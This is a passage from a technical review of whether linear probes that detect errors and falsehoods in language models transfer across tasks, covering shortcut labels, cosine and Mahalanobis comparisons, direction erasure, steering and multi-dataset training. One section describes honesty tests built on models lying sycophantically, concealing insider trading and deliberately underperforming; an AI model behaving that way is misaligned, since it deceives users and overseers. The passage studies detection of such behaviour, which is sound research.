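| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA (in-domain) | 0.752 | 0.687 | −0.065 |
| | HaluEval | 0.694 | 0.710 | +0.016 |
| | PopQA | 0.642 | 0.678 | +0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TriviaQA (in-domain) | 0.615 | 0.732 | +0.116 |
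| | HaluEval | 0.607 | 0.678 | +0.071 |
| | PopQA | 0.585 | 0.573 | −0.012 |

For Gemma and Llama, the in-domain score fell and both transfer scores rose, as one would expect if the ordinary detectors had relied on shortcuts in TriviaQA. Gemma's transfer gains were large. Its ordinary detector was barely better than chance on PopQA, while its four-class detector was somewhat useful there.

Qwen does not fit this pattern, because its in-domain score rose sharply while its PopQA score fell slightly. The ordinary Qwen detector was weak on TriviaQA, so its gain on HaluEval may partly reflect a poor starting point. Requests for clarification, which made up 15.6% of Qwen's responses on PopQA, may also have lowered its score there.

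### Other possible reasons for the improvement

The four-class detectors use different labels from the ordinary ones and also read a different token. A model that has just read "Hartford True" may compute whether "True" fits, which it might not do at the end of a plain answer. Poulis and colleagues found that asking a model to judge a statement improved some kinds of transfer with the same labels. The added word could have a similar effect.

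Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest training a detector with ordinary labels at the added word. If this detector transferred as well as the four-class detector, the improvement would be due to the added word, but if it transferred as badly as the ordinary detector, the four-class labels would be the better explanation.

One of their own tests suggests that the choice of token matters. They applied the four-class detectors to the last token of plain TriviaQA answers, with no added word. The neural-network detector for Gemma scored 0.70, but those for Llama and Qwen were no better than chance. For those two models, the detectors had apparently learned something specific to the added word rather than a signal also present at the end of the answer.

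The labels also may not remove shortcuts completely. In the earlier example, "True" is right for 70% of short answers and "False" is right for 70% of long ones. A probe that classifies "True" as right only after short answers and "False" as right only after long ones would therefore be 70% accurate, the same as a probe using length with ordinary labels. It would need both length and the added word, because neither predicts the label alone.

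A linear probe that receives length and the added word as separate numbers cannot learn this combination, but a small neural network can, a possibility Bhandari and colleagues mention. On the four-class task, their neural networks beat the best linear probe by 0.05 to 0.10 on TriviaQA. They present this as evidence that a single direction misses part of the correctness signal, but the advantage could also come from combining a shortcut with the added word. Training a network on only the answer's length and the added word would show how much of the score those two inputs can reproduce.

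The transfer gains are some evidence against the detectors having learned dataset shortcuts, because a shortcut found only in TriviaQA should not help on PopQA. They do not rule out a shortcut common to all three datasets, such as rare names in the hard questions.

Llama's gains are also small enough to need a closer comparison. The two kinds of detector were not always tested on the same answers. Each answer appears twice in a four-class test set, so that set would be exactly twice as large as the ordinary one if both used the same answers. For Llama on PopQA, the four-class set had 1,420 examples and the ordinary set had 2,883. The published significance tests compare each detector with chance, not with the other detector.

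Even if the labels caused the whole improvement, the result would apply only to factual recall, since TriviaQA, HaluEval and PopQA all ask for facts. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that models have a transferable signal and that the lack of one cannot explain poor transfer. This is reasonable for transfer between sets of factual questions, where Orgad and colleagues and Azizian and colleagues had already found that detectors transfer. The dispute is about transfer across skills, such as from trivia to arithmetic, and nobody has yet published a four-class test of that.

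### Transfer that wording cannot explain

There is direct evidence that some probes for true and false statements transfer without relying on wording. Garg trained text classifiers on the statements that Marks and Tegmark had used, giving them only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters. The classifiers did not use a language model, so they could learn patterns in wording but could not draw on information about cities or Spanish. He tested them on the same transfers as the published probes. The table shows accuracy, where 0.50 is chance.

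| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, Llama 2 13B | Probe, Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, plain | Cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the top two rows, wording does not help identify errors, yet the probes are almost perfect. A probe that had learned only verbal patterns in number comparisons could not detect errors in Spanish translations, so these probes must rely on something else in the hidden states.

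The other two rows show how a narrow training set can produce a shortcut. Within the "larger than" dataset, the text classifier reached an accuracy of 0.99 from wording alone, because a statement that starts with "Ninety-eight is larger than" is almost certain to be true. The pattern is reversed in the "smaller than" dataset, where the text classifier got every statement wrong. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe got 93% of them wrong, as expected if it had learned the same pattern. Training on both datasets breaks the link between a high first number and truth, much as the four-class labels break the link between a short answer and the label.

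The failure on negated cities could also come from Bürger and colleagues' flipping direction, which would make a probe rank negated statements backwards. That direction is a feature of the hidden states, not a pattern in the wording. The text classifier did badly there because it had memorised pairs of cities and countries, and the negated dataset contains the same pairs with the labels reversed.

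Garg's comparison shows that poor transfer is not inevitable and that probes learn more than wording. However, it is only indirect evidence about error detectors, and it rules out only features that a classifier can find in the text. It does not rule out features that depend on what the model knows, such as how familiar a name is.

### Recalling facts and getting them right

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that detectors do rely on such a feature, because hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on stored knowledge about the subject, which often, but not always, accompanies a correct answer. For example, a model with no stored knowledge about Brenda Johnston may invent a birthplace for her. A model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may say he was born there, and it produces this error in much the same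 way as a correct fact about him.

To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B about the parents, spouses and birth dates of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. They then blocked later tokens from attending to the person's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning that it depended on what the model had learned about the person. They called all other errors unassociated. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

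The table gives AUROCs for telling each kind of error from correct answers. The probe rows show results for probes trained separately on each kind.

| Model | Method | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| | Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| | Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | Probe on the last token | 0.92 | 0.63 |
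| | Probability of the answer | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| | Popularity of the person | 0.84 | 0.52 |

A person's popularity, measured by monthly views of their Wikipedia page, detected unassociated errors nearly as well as the probe did, even though it involves no hidden states. For the least popular people, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 5% were correct. For the most popular, 34% were unassociated errors, 14% were associated errors and 52% were correct.

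Part of this contrast comes from the method. Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by how the model had produced them, using correct answers as the standard, so associated errors were bound to resemble correct answers in at least one respect. They acknowledge this for the attention results but point to similar patterns when they disturbed other parts of the computation. The probes also scored above chance on associated errors, so the hidden states contain some information about correctness beyond recall.

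In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) avoided the sorting problem by training small language models on biographies of invented people and varying how often a surname determined an attribute such as birthplace. As the link grew stronger, linear probes and the other detectors they tested became much worse at recognising errors. They found the same trend in two larger existing models on SimpleQA. When the names in the question and answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, most detectors were barely better than chance.

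Neither team tested transfer between datasets, but their results suggest why a detector might transfer only between sets of trivia questions. If it has learned to recognise failed recall, it will work on any dataset where failed recall causes most errors. In arithmetic, the model can know every fact it needs and still miscalculate. In reading comprehension, the answer is in the passage, so knowledge of the subject matters less. The detector would therefore be of little use for identifying wrong answers in these two tasks.

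The mix of errors could also change a detector's score without any change in the detector. If $p$ is the share of unassociated errors, and $A_u$ and $A_a$ are the detector's AUROCs on unassociated and associated errors, its overall AUROC is

$$A = p\,A_u + (1-p)\,A_a$$

A detector that scores 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.50 on associated ones would score 0.86 on Llama's errors, 84% of which were unassociated. It would score 0.59 on a dataset where only 20% of the errors were unassociated. A set of questions about famous people or common misconceptions might have a similar mix of errors, even though it tests factual recall just as TriviaQA does.

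Recall is not clearly a shortcut, because it helps a model answer trivia questions correctly, unlike the length of an answer or the presence of JSON. A detector that relies on recall has learned a signal specific to that skill, and removing misleading patterns from the trivia questions would not make the detector work on arithmetic.

Some transfer results do not fit this explanation. Orgad and colleagues' trivia detectors transferred to mathematics, where recall of a named subject should not matter. PopQA's questions are about obscure subjects, so most errors should be unassociated and easy to detect, but Bhandari and colleagues' detectors did worse on PopQA than on HaluEval in all three models. The clarification requests may have lowered those scores, however. A direct test would be to sort the errors in several trivia datasets by Cheang and colleagues' method and check whether a detector's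 transfer score rises with the share of unassociated errors.

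## Comparing the directions that detectors learn on different tasks

A linear detector is a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state, so researchers can compare two detectors' weights directly as well as comparing their scores. If a trivia detector and an arithmetic detector relied on the same signal, their correctness directions should be similar. They usually look very different, but part of that difference can come from how researchers measure it and from chance variation in the training data.

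### Cosine similarity and the AUROC it implies

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to orthogonal. In Qwen 2.5 7B, whose hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions typically differs from zero by about 0.017.

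An idealised example shows why the angle should matter for transfer. Suppose the hidden states of correct answers in the target dataset form a Gaussian cloud with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and those of wrong answers form an identical cloud centred $d$ standard deviations away. The best detector scores answers by their position along the line between the two centres. A detector from another task uses a direction whose angle to that line has cosine $c$.

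Take a random correct answer and a random wrong one, and subtract the second score from the first. The average difference is $cd\sigma$, because only the part of the gap that lies along the detector's direction affects the scores. The standard deviation of the difference is $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, because each score contributes a variance of $\sigma^2$. The AUROC is the chance that the difference is positive:

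$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{cd}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

| Cosine with the best direction | $d=1$ | $d=2$ | $d=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

The derivation is an illustration, since real hidden states do not form round clouds. But it shows that a detector can transfer usefully at a cosine of 0.5, and that AUROC at the same cosine can vary widely with how far apart the correct and wrong answers are.

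The bell-curve assumption can work well on real scores. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) scored correct and wrong answers to ARC-Challenge science questions along a difference-of-means direction in Qwen-2.5-1.5B. The two averages were 0.034 apart and the standard deviations were about 0.048, so $d$ was about 0.71. The formula then gives an AUROC of 0.69, close to the measured 0.693.

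### Directions, sparse probes and clusters

Azizian and colleagues compared the directions of the probes used in their transfer matrix. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most cosine similarities between probes were below 0.5. The clearest exception was the pair trained on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which had a cosine above 0.7, and probes transferred well between those two datasets. The other two models showed similar patterns with even lower cosines.

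The team then trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. These probes did as well on their own datasets as the ordinary ones, and they let the team count how many of the 3,584 numbers two probes both used. The overlap was more than 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions but less than 15% for most pairs.

The hidden states clustered by task when plotted with t-SNE, a method that places points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. Trivia-style datasets mixed slightly, while biology and mathematics were separate from the rest. The hidden states differed much less between right and wrong answers than between tasks.

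In a last test, Azizian and colleagues restricted a probe for one task to combinations of the directions learned on the six other tasks, and used labelled answers from the target task to find the best combination. This probe still did worse than one trained on the target task without the restriction. They conclude that models probably have several geometries of truth, which they call "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent".

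These results show that the detectors did not all learn the same direction, but calling the directions orthogonal is an overstatement. A cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees and is about 18 times the typical cosine between random directions in this space. Directions with this cosine partly overlap, even if the overlap is too small for good transfer.

The clusters are weak evidence about directions. Adding the same vector to every hidden state in a dataset moves the whole cluster, but it changes all scores by the same amount, so the AUROC stays the same. Bürger and colleagues' model of true and false statements has both a separate average for each dataset and a truth direction common to all of them. Clustering does create a problem for thresholds, because a detector's scores on a new task may all be too high or too low.

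The restricted probe is also inconclusive because its result is compatible with a signal shared across tasks. Suppose every task had both a shared signal and one of its own. A combination of the other tasks' directions could capture the shared signal but not the target task's own signal, so the restricted probe would still do worse than a freely trained one. The test therefore shows only that each task has a signal of its own.

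Low overlap between sparse probes is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Vaddi and Vaddi's sparse detectors shared only 47% of their neurons between random seeds, so an overlap of 15% between tasks is low, but much less extreme than it would be if the baseline were 100%.

### The correlation between cosine and transfer loss

Azizian and colleagues also compared each pair's cosine similarity with its transfer loss, the gap between the transferred probe's AUROC and that of a probe trained on the test dataset. Pairs with more similar directions had smaller transfer losses, with a correlation of 0.59. They describe the low similarity as "the cause for the performance drops".

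The correlation does not establish this, because the angle between two detectors describes their mismatch but cannot explain what caused it. In the round-cloud example, the cosine and the separation of the target classes together determine the AUROC, regardless of why the directions differ.

The three main explanations for poor transfer all predict that low cosine similarity between detectors' directions goes with low transfer scores. If a trivia detector relied on a shortcut such as answer length, its direction would be less similar to the arithmetic detector's, and it would score lower on arithmetic. The same would happen if the two tasks had separate skill-specific signals, or if a shared signal were mixed with patterns that hold in only one dataset.

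The relationship is also fairly loose. A correlation of 0.59 means the cosine accounts for 35% of the variation in transfer loss. The paper's p-value of 0.000038 comes from treating all 42 ordered pairs of datasets as independent. But the cosine is the same in both directions, so there are only 21 different cosines, and each dataset appears in six of them. With 21 independent points, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.005, so chance is still an unlikely explanation, though less unlikely than the published figure implies.

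To find out why the directions differ, researchers would have to change a possible cause and measure the directions again. For example, they could train detectors with Bhandari and colleagues' four-class labels, which make answer length uninformative by itself. If the directions for two tasks moved closer together and transfer improved, shortcuts would have caused part of the original angle between them.

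### How sampling noise lowers a cosine

Two detectors trained on different samples from one dataset should learn the same direction, apart from noise, but the noise can be large. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* trained ten probes to detect toxic text, each on a different set of 500 examples from the same data, and the average cosine between their directions was only 0.25. A cosine of 0.25 between detectors for two different tasks might therefore reflect small training sets as much as different signals.

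The type of probe also affects how similar the directions are. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) repeatedly split its data in half and compared the directions from the two halves. For English text in one model, the average cosine was 0.86 for differences of means but 0.52 for logistic regression, the method that Azizian and colleagues used. Logistic regression can spread its weight across related hidden-state values in many ways that give nearly the same predictions.

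For differences of means, a formula in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) gives the cosine to expect from noise alone. For two independent estimates of the same direction, each based on $n$ answers per class, and hidden states of $k$ numbers, it amounts to

$$\frac{1}{1+2k/(nd^2)}$$

For hidden states of 3,584 numbers and class means two standard deviations apart, the expected cosine between the directions learned from two samples is 0.85 with 10,000 answers per class, 0.36 with 1,000 and 0.03 with 50. The formula assumes that each class spreads equally in all directions, so it cannot give exact values for a real model, but it does show how misleading a low cosine can be. With 1,000 answers per class, each learned direction has a cosine of about 0.60 with the true direction, so both detectors would have an AUROC of 0.80 on either sample, with no loss in transfer, even though the cosine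 between them is 0.36.

In the most direct follow-up to Azizian and colleagues' finding, Armstrong and colleagues (October 2026) compared correctness directions from ARC-Challenge, the biology questions in MMLU (a large multiple-choice exam) and TruthfulQA. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state for the wrong options from the hidden state for the correct one, then averaged the differences over up to 50 questions. The models were given the answers rather than generating them. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, no cosine similarity between directions from different datasets exceeded 0.31, and in three of the models every cosine was below 0.16 in absolute value.

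These cosines appear to replicate the earlier result, but the ARC direction worked better on MMLU than MMLU's own direction did, even though the two are nearly at right angles. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, choosing the option that scored highest along the ARC direction was 20.4 percentage points more accurate on MMLU biology than choosing the most probable option, while the direction from MMLU biology gave no improvement. In Gemma-2-2B, the gains were 19.7 points with the ARC direction and 7.7 with MMLU's own.

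The difference is probably due to noise in the MMLU direction. MMLU subjects had only 10 to 30 training questions each, some of them ambiguous, and Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of those examples. The finding changed in a later version of the study with 12 models, where directions from knowledge benchmarks agree with one another and only those from TruthfulQA remain nearly orthogonal to them.

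Transfer results better support the separation of TruthfulQA. In the three smallest models, the ARC direction improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 points, while a direction learned on TruthfulQA itself improved it by 38 to 45 points. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, the ARC direction lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points. The ARC direction also failed to help pick the best of five answers that a model had written to each TriviaQA question. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% if the best answer were always picked. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this failure to the change from short supplied answers to longer free text.

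*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) compared directions from different hallucination datasets, using agreement within each dataset as a baseline. Cosines between datasets were at most 0.154, ignoring sign, and agreement within a dataset was about seven times as high, so noise does not explain most of the difference. Because agreement within a dataset is so high, the paper favours the explanation that datasets contain different types of hallucination over the explanation that they differ only in prompts, formatting and labelling. But examples within a dataset usually share their prompts and labelling too, so this comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

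### Weighting the cosine by the spread of the data

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying et al., February 2026) argues that plain cosine similarity is misleading because hidden states vary far more along some directions than others. A large weight on a number that barely changes has almost no effect on a probe's scores, but plain cosine similarity still counts it in full. In the paper's data from Llama 3.3 70B, each hidden state had 8,192 numbers, but the states had fewer than 200 effective dimensions.

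The earlier formula extends to unequal spread. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the class means, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies within a class and how the numbers vary together. For a probe with weights $w$, the average difference between a correct and a wrong answer's score is $w^\top\delta$, and its variance is $2w^\top\Sigma w$. Therefore

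$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top\delta}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top\Sigma w}}\right)$$

The best direction is no longer the line between the means. It is $v=\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which puts less weight on noisy numbers. Replacing $\delta$ with $\Sigma v$ gives the same formula as before:

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{c_\Sigma D}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad c_\Sigma=\frac{w^\top\Sigma v}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}\,\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}},\qquad D=\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

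The weighted cosine $c_\Sigma$, or Mahalanobis cosine, measures how similarly two probes score the target data. $D$ is the distance between the class means, adjusted for spread.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first has a standard deviation of 1, and its average is 2 higher for correct answers. The second is unrelated to correctness, so the best weights are (1, 0). The table shows how two transferred probes perform.

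| Spread of the second number | Transferred weights | Plain cosine | Weighted cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1, 3) | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 10 | (1, 0.3) | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

The first probe scores nearly as well as the best one, though it looks very different, because its large weight is on a number that hardly varies. Even a small weight on a very noisy number adds a lot of noise, so the second probe does much worse than the best one despite looking almost identical to it.

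Ying's team tested ten kinds of truth and lying. Five came from a new dataset of true and false claims:

- empirical claims, such as the number of human chromosomes
- definitional claims, such as the number of sides of a triangle
- logical claims
- fictional claims, such as whether Peter Pan can fly
- ethical judgements of everyday actions

Another tested sycophantic lying, in which the model drops its original answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. In expectation-inverted lying, the model is expected to give a false reply, which separates literal truth from honesty in context. The other three came from existing honesty tests and covered role-play, concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance.

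Probes transferred well across most of these domains but failed on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. Plain cosine barely distinguished successful from failed transfer. It was close to zero both for a definitional probe that scored 0.99 on empirical claims and for a sycophancy probe that scored 0.60 on definitional claims. Across all pairs, weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, while plain cosine explained 56%.

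A follow-up paper, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), extended the result to other layers and models and to tasks such as guessing an author's gender or a review's sentiment. Weighted cosine had an $R^2$ above 0.93 in all eight settings, while plain cosine's was as low as 0.06.

The follow-up also proved why the relationship is nearly a straight line. The two studies calculate the spread over all the target data, so it includes both the spread within each class and the gap between the class means. If the classes are equal in size and far apart, a probe whose class averages lie $s$ standard deviations apart has a weighted cosine of $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$ and an AUROC of $\Phi(s/\sqrt2)$.

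| $s$ | Weighted cosine | AUROC | $0.5+0.58\times$ cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Both quantities flatten out as $s$ grows, and the two curves nearly cancel, so an $R^2$ close to 1 is largely a consequence of algebra. The $R^2$ would be high whether probes failed because of shortcuts, separate signals or anything else. Like Azizian and colleagues' correlation, it is therefore not evidence of a particular cause.

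The weighted cosine also requires labelled data from the target task, both to train the comparison probe and to measure the spread. Anyone with those labels could measure the transfer score directly. Ying and colleagues acknowledge the need for labels and suggest using a comparison probe trained without them, such as one from contrast-consistent search.

The reply undermines the inference that probes with a low plain cosine detect separate signals, but it does not overturn the transfer results for error detectors. It does not change Azizian and colleagues' AUROCs, and by the formula above, a probe that performs far worse than the best one must have a low weighted cosine with it.

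### Error detectors are a harder case

The straight-line relationship depends on conditions that error detectors often don't meet. Ying and colleagues used easy datasets, on which every probe had an in-domain AUROC above 0.95. By the formula, an error detector with an in-domain AUROC of 0.85 has class means only about 1.5 standard deviations apart. At distances this small, the slope of the line differs from task to task. In simulations with distances from 0.1 to 2, a single line fitted to all tasks had an $R^2$ of only 0.67.

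The follow-up reports distances above 20 for all its real datasets, but the true distances are probably much smaller, so these figures are weak evidence that the datasets avoid this problem. The follow-up calculated the distances on the same examples it used for training, and there were fewer examples than dimensions. A linear boundary can separate such data almost perfectly by chance. The close fit on held-out data is better evidence that the relationship holds for these datasets.

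Unequal numbers of correct and wrong answers also change the slope. In simulations where the share of one class ranged from 50% down to 0.4%, the $R^2$ fell to 0.84. On the real data, replacing logistic regression with the difference of means as the comparison probe lowered the $R^2$ to 0.79. Natural error rates vary widely between tasks, so for detectors trained on naturally occurring mistakes, a weighted cosine of 0.5 could correspond to quite different AUROCs on trivia and arithmetic.

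### Removing directions to find shared and specific signals

Removing a direction from the hidden states and checking which probes stop working is more informative than measuring angles between directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports two such experiments.

The first uses iterative nullspace projection. Ying's team trained a linear probe on all domains at once, then removed its direction from every hidden state. If $w$ has length 1, this means replacing $h$ with

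$$h-(w^\top h)\,w$$

After $w$ is removed, every hidden state has a score of zero along it. The team trained a new probe on the remaining hidden states, removed its direction too, and continued until they had five directions that worked across domains. They then repeated the procedure on smaller groups of domains, to remove directions shared only within each group, and finally on each domain separately.

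The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% for logical claims to 100% for insider trading. The directions from the final stage were mostly accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere. The hidden states therefore contained both general and domain-specific directions.

The order of removal affects which directions count as domain-specific. The team removed the general directions first, so the domain-specific ones are whatever the earlier probes missed. A feature that works weakly in all domains could remain and later look specific to the domain where it is strongest. The results do not prove that the model computes general and specific signals separately.

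The second experiment used LEACE, a method that removes all linear information about a chosen property while changing the hidden states as little as possible. The team erased the information that predicted truth in one domain, then retrained probes on every domain. Probes for that domain fell to chance, but probes for the other domains remained perfect on their own data. Each of the other domains must therefore have some signal that predicts truth there but not in the first domain.

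These retrained probes no longer transferred equally well to all the other domains. They still worked on some and failed completely on others, depending on which domain the team had erased. This suggests that some signals are common to several domains but not all. The team also fitted a mathematical model that divides the hidden space into parts used by different groups of domains. In the fitted model, parts shared by three to six domains had the most importance. That result is more tentative, because the fit favours few parts over many, and one part shared by six domains can explain far more of the transfer results than a part used by one.

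Sycophancy probes were more similar to other truth probes, and transferred better, before post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) than after it. For the Qwen models, though, this difference appeared only when researchers fit the probes with a much stronger penalty on large weights, so the comparison depends partly on the fitting method.

### Steering along general and specific directions

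A direction can predict truth without affecting what the model writes. Ying's team tested for an effect by adding directions to the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions. Each question came with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The measure was the change in

$$\ln P(\text{correct answer})-\ln P(\text{wrong answer})$$

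Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increased the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduced those odds by about 7%. The successful directions mostly made the wrong answer less probable, while the general direction made both answers more probable but increased the wrong one more.

Neither kind had much effect when the model initially preferred the wrong answer. The effects were largest, at about +0.10 and −0.11, when the model was already most confident in the correct answer. The specific directions therefore reinforced what the model already knew and rarely corrected mistakes.

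The test also favoured the specific directions, because its questions were factual and many of those directions came from factual datasets. The general direction's training data also included sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy hurt performance even more than the general one did. A general direction trained without sycophancy data might have done better.

A direction that steers a model poorly can still be useful for detection. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found in three models that the direction that best detects a concept differs from the one that best steers it. It also notes that the margin between two answers can change without changing which answer the model gives. The steering results are therefore better evidence about how to influence a model than about whether one detector could work across tasks.

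### One signal or several

A single direction can work on many tasks even if the tasks don't share a signal. Suppose correctness on trivia depends only on the first number in the hidden state, and correctness on arithmetic only on the second. On each task, the class means are two standard deviations apart. A probe that weights the two numbers equally adds two unrelated signals. It has a cosine of 0.71 with each task's best direction, so it still scores 0.84 on both tasks.

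With seven such tasks, the combined probe's score would fall to 0.70 on each, but it would be 0.95 if the class means were six standard deviations apart. The easier the datasets are to classify, the harder it is to tell a shared signal from a combination of separate ones. Ying's team suggests that such a combination may explain the steering result: the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and only the specific ones may influence the output.

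A mixture cannot explain all of their findings, however. A probe trained only on definitional claims scored 0.99 on empirical ones, although it had no empirical examples to add to a mixture. If the two kinds of truth had unrelated signals, it should have scored about 0.50. The two domains must share something, but this could include features of the dataset, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the true claims and their false versions in both domains and the team presented them all in the same way.

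*The Confidence Manifold* reports that correctness occupies between two and eight dimensions of the hidden state in eleven models from five families. Even in a two-dimensional space, two detectors can be at right angles, and they could be described as using either two signals or different parts of the same one. Transfer depends on whether the part that a detector learned still separates correct from wrong answers on the new task.

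There is still little geometric evidence about ordinary mistakes. Ying's team mainly studied claims that a model read and lies that contradicted what it appeared to believe. In their sycophancy data, for example, they first asked the model each question without pressuring it, to find out what it would answer. The signal that exposes such a lie may be missing when the model does not know the right answer.

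Researchers could repeat the erasure experiments with error detectors by erasing everything that linearly predicts correctness on trivia, training a new arithmetic detector on what remains, and comparing its score on arithmetic with the original detector's. As a control, they would erase the same number of directions unrelated to correctness. If the score fell clearly further than in the control, the two tasks would share part of their error signal. If it did not fall, arithmetic would have enough signal of its own, though some of the erased signal might still have worked on both tasks.

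## Attempts to train a general detector

A general correctness signal can't be distinguished from a pattern specific to one dataset using that dataset alone, so several teams have trained one detector on many datasets. In leave-one-out training, they test the detector on a dataset excluded from training, which imitates an unfamiliar task. In pooled training, the training data also includes labelled examples from the test dataset, so a high score may only mean that the detector has learned each task separately.

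### Training on 41 datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, first trained a logistic regression on TruthfulQA for Llama 2 7B Chat and found the usual poor transfer. The regression was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Asking the model whether each answer was right gave 63% accuracy in both tests. Fine-tuning the whole model on TruthfulQA transferred only slightly better than the regression, with accuracy falling from 80% to 57%.

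They then collected 49 datasets covering 17 types of task, including sentiment, fact checking, pronouns and arithmetic. They kept the eight datasets from three of these types for testing: short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion. The other 41 datasets supplied up to 800 training examples each.

The probe's input is not a whole hidden state. Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens and contribute to the next hidden state. Llama 2 7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total, and each outputs 128 numbers per token. Liu and colleagues chose among them as follows:

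1. They trained a small probe on each head's output, using the training data from all 41 datasets together.
2. They measured the accuracy of all 1,024 probes on validation examples from each dataset.
3. For each dataset, they kept the one or two heads with the most accurate probes.
4. They joined the outputs of the selected heads, without duplicates, and trained the final probe on the result.

The final probe therefore uses the outputs of at most 82 heads, a total of 10,496 numbers. A head that is useful for only one dataset can still be selected, which fits the team's hypothesis that different heads carry different aspects of truthfulness. Keeping more heads per dataset slightly lowered accuracy. Probes trained on head outputs were at least three percentage points more accurate on new tasks than probes trained on ordinary hidden states. The team made all these choices without using the test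 tasks, whereas Orgad and colleagues chose the layer and token using labelled answers from the test dataset.

The table shows accuracy for Llama 2 7B Chat in three test settings, averaged over the eight test datasets.

| Setting | Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means | Asking the model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | 41 datasets from other types of task | 69% | 70% | 65% | 78% |
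| Cross-domain | The same, plus other datasets of the tested type | 71% | 70% | 66% | 76% |
| In-domain | All of these, plus examples from the test dataset | 79% | 72% | 69% | 85% |

The cross-task setting is stricter than ordinary leave-one-out training because it excludes a whole type of task from training, but logistic regression was still 15 points more accurate in this setting than when trained on TruthfulQA alone. The gain over simpler methods varied between models. On Mistral 7B, the difference of means reached 77% accuracy, compared with 64% for the better of two untrained methods. On Llama 2 13B, it reached 74%, compared with 73% for asking the model.

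Two of the eight test datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, were not entirely new, because the training tasks included versions of them in which GPT-4 had rewritten the short answers as full sentences. The overlap probably did not raise the average much, because the difference of means scored 72% on TriviaQA and 59% on Natural Questions, no better than on the other test datasets.

### Why variety mattered more than volume

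Accuracy on new tasks generally rose as Liu and colleagues increased the number of training task types from one to 14. The number of examples per dataset mattered far less. Ten did about as well as 800, even though using ten cut the training set from more than 30,000 examples to about 400.

An idealised example shows how this can happen. Suppose that in every dataset, correct and wrong answers differ by one standard deviation along a direction that all datasets share, and by two along a direction that matters only in that dataset. All these directions are at right angles. With plenty of data, a difference-of-means probe trained on $m$ datasets of equal size has the direction

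$$w = g + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i$$

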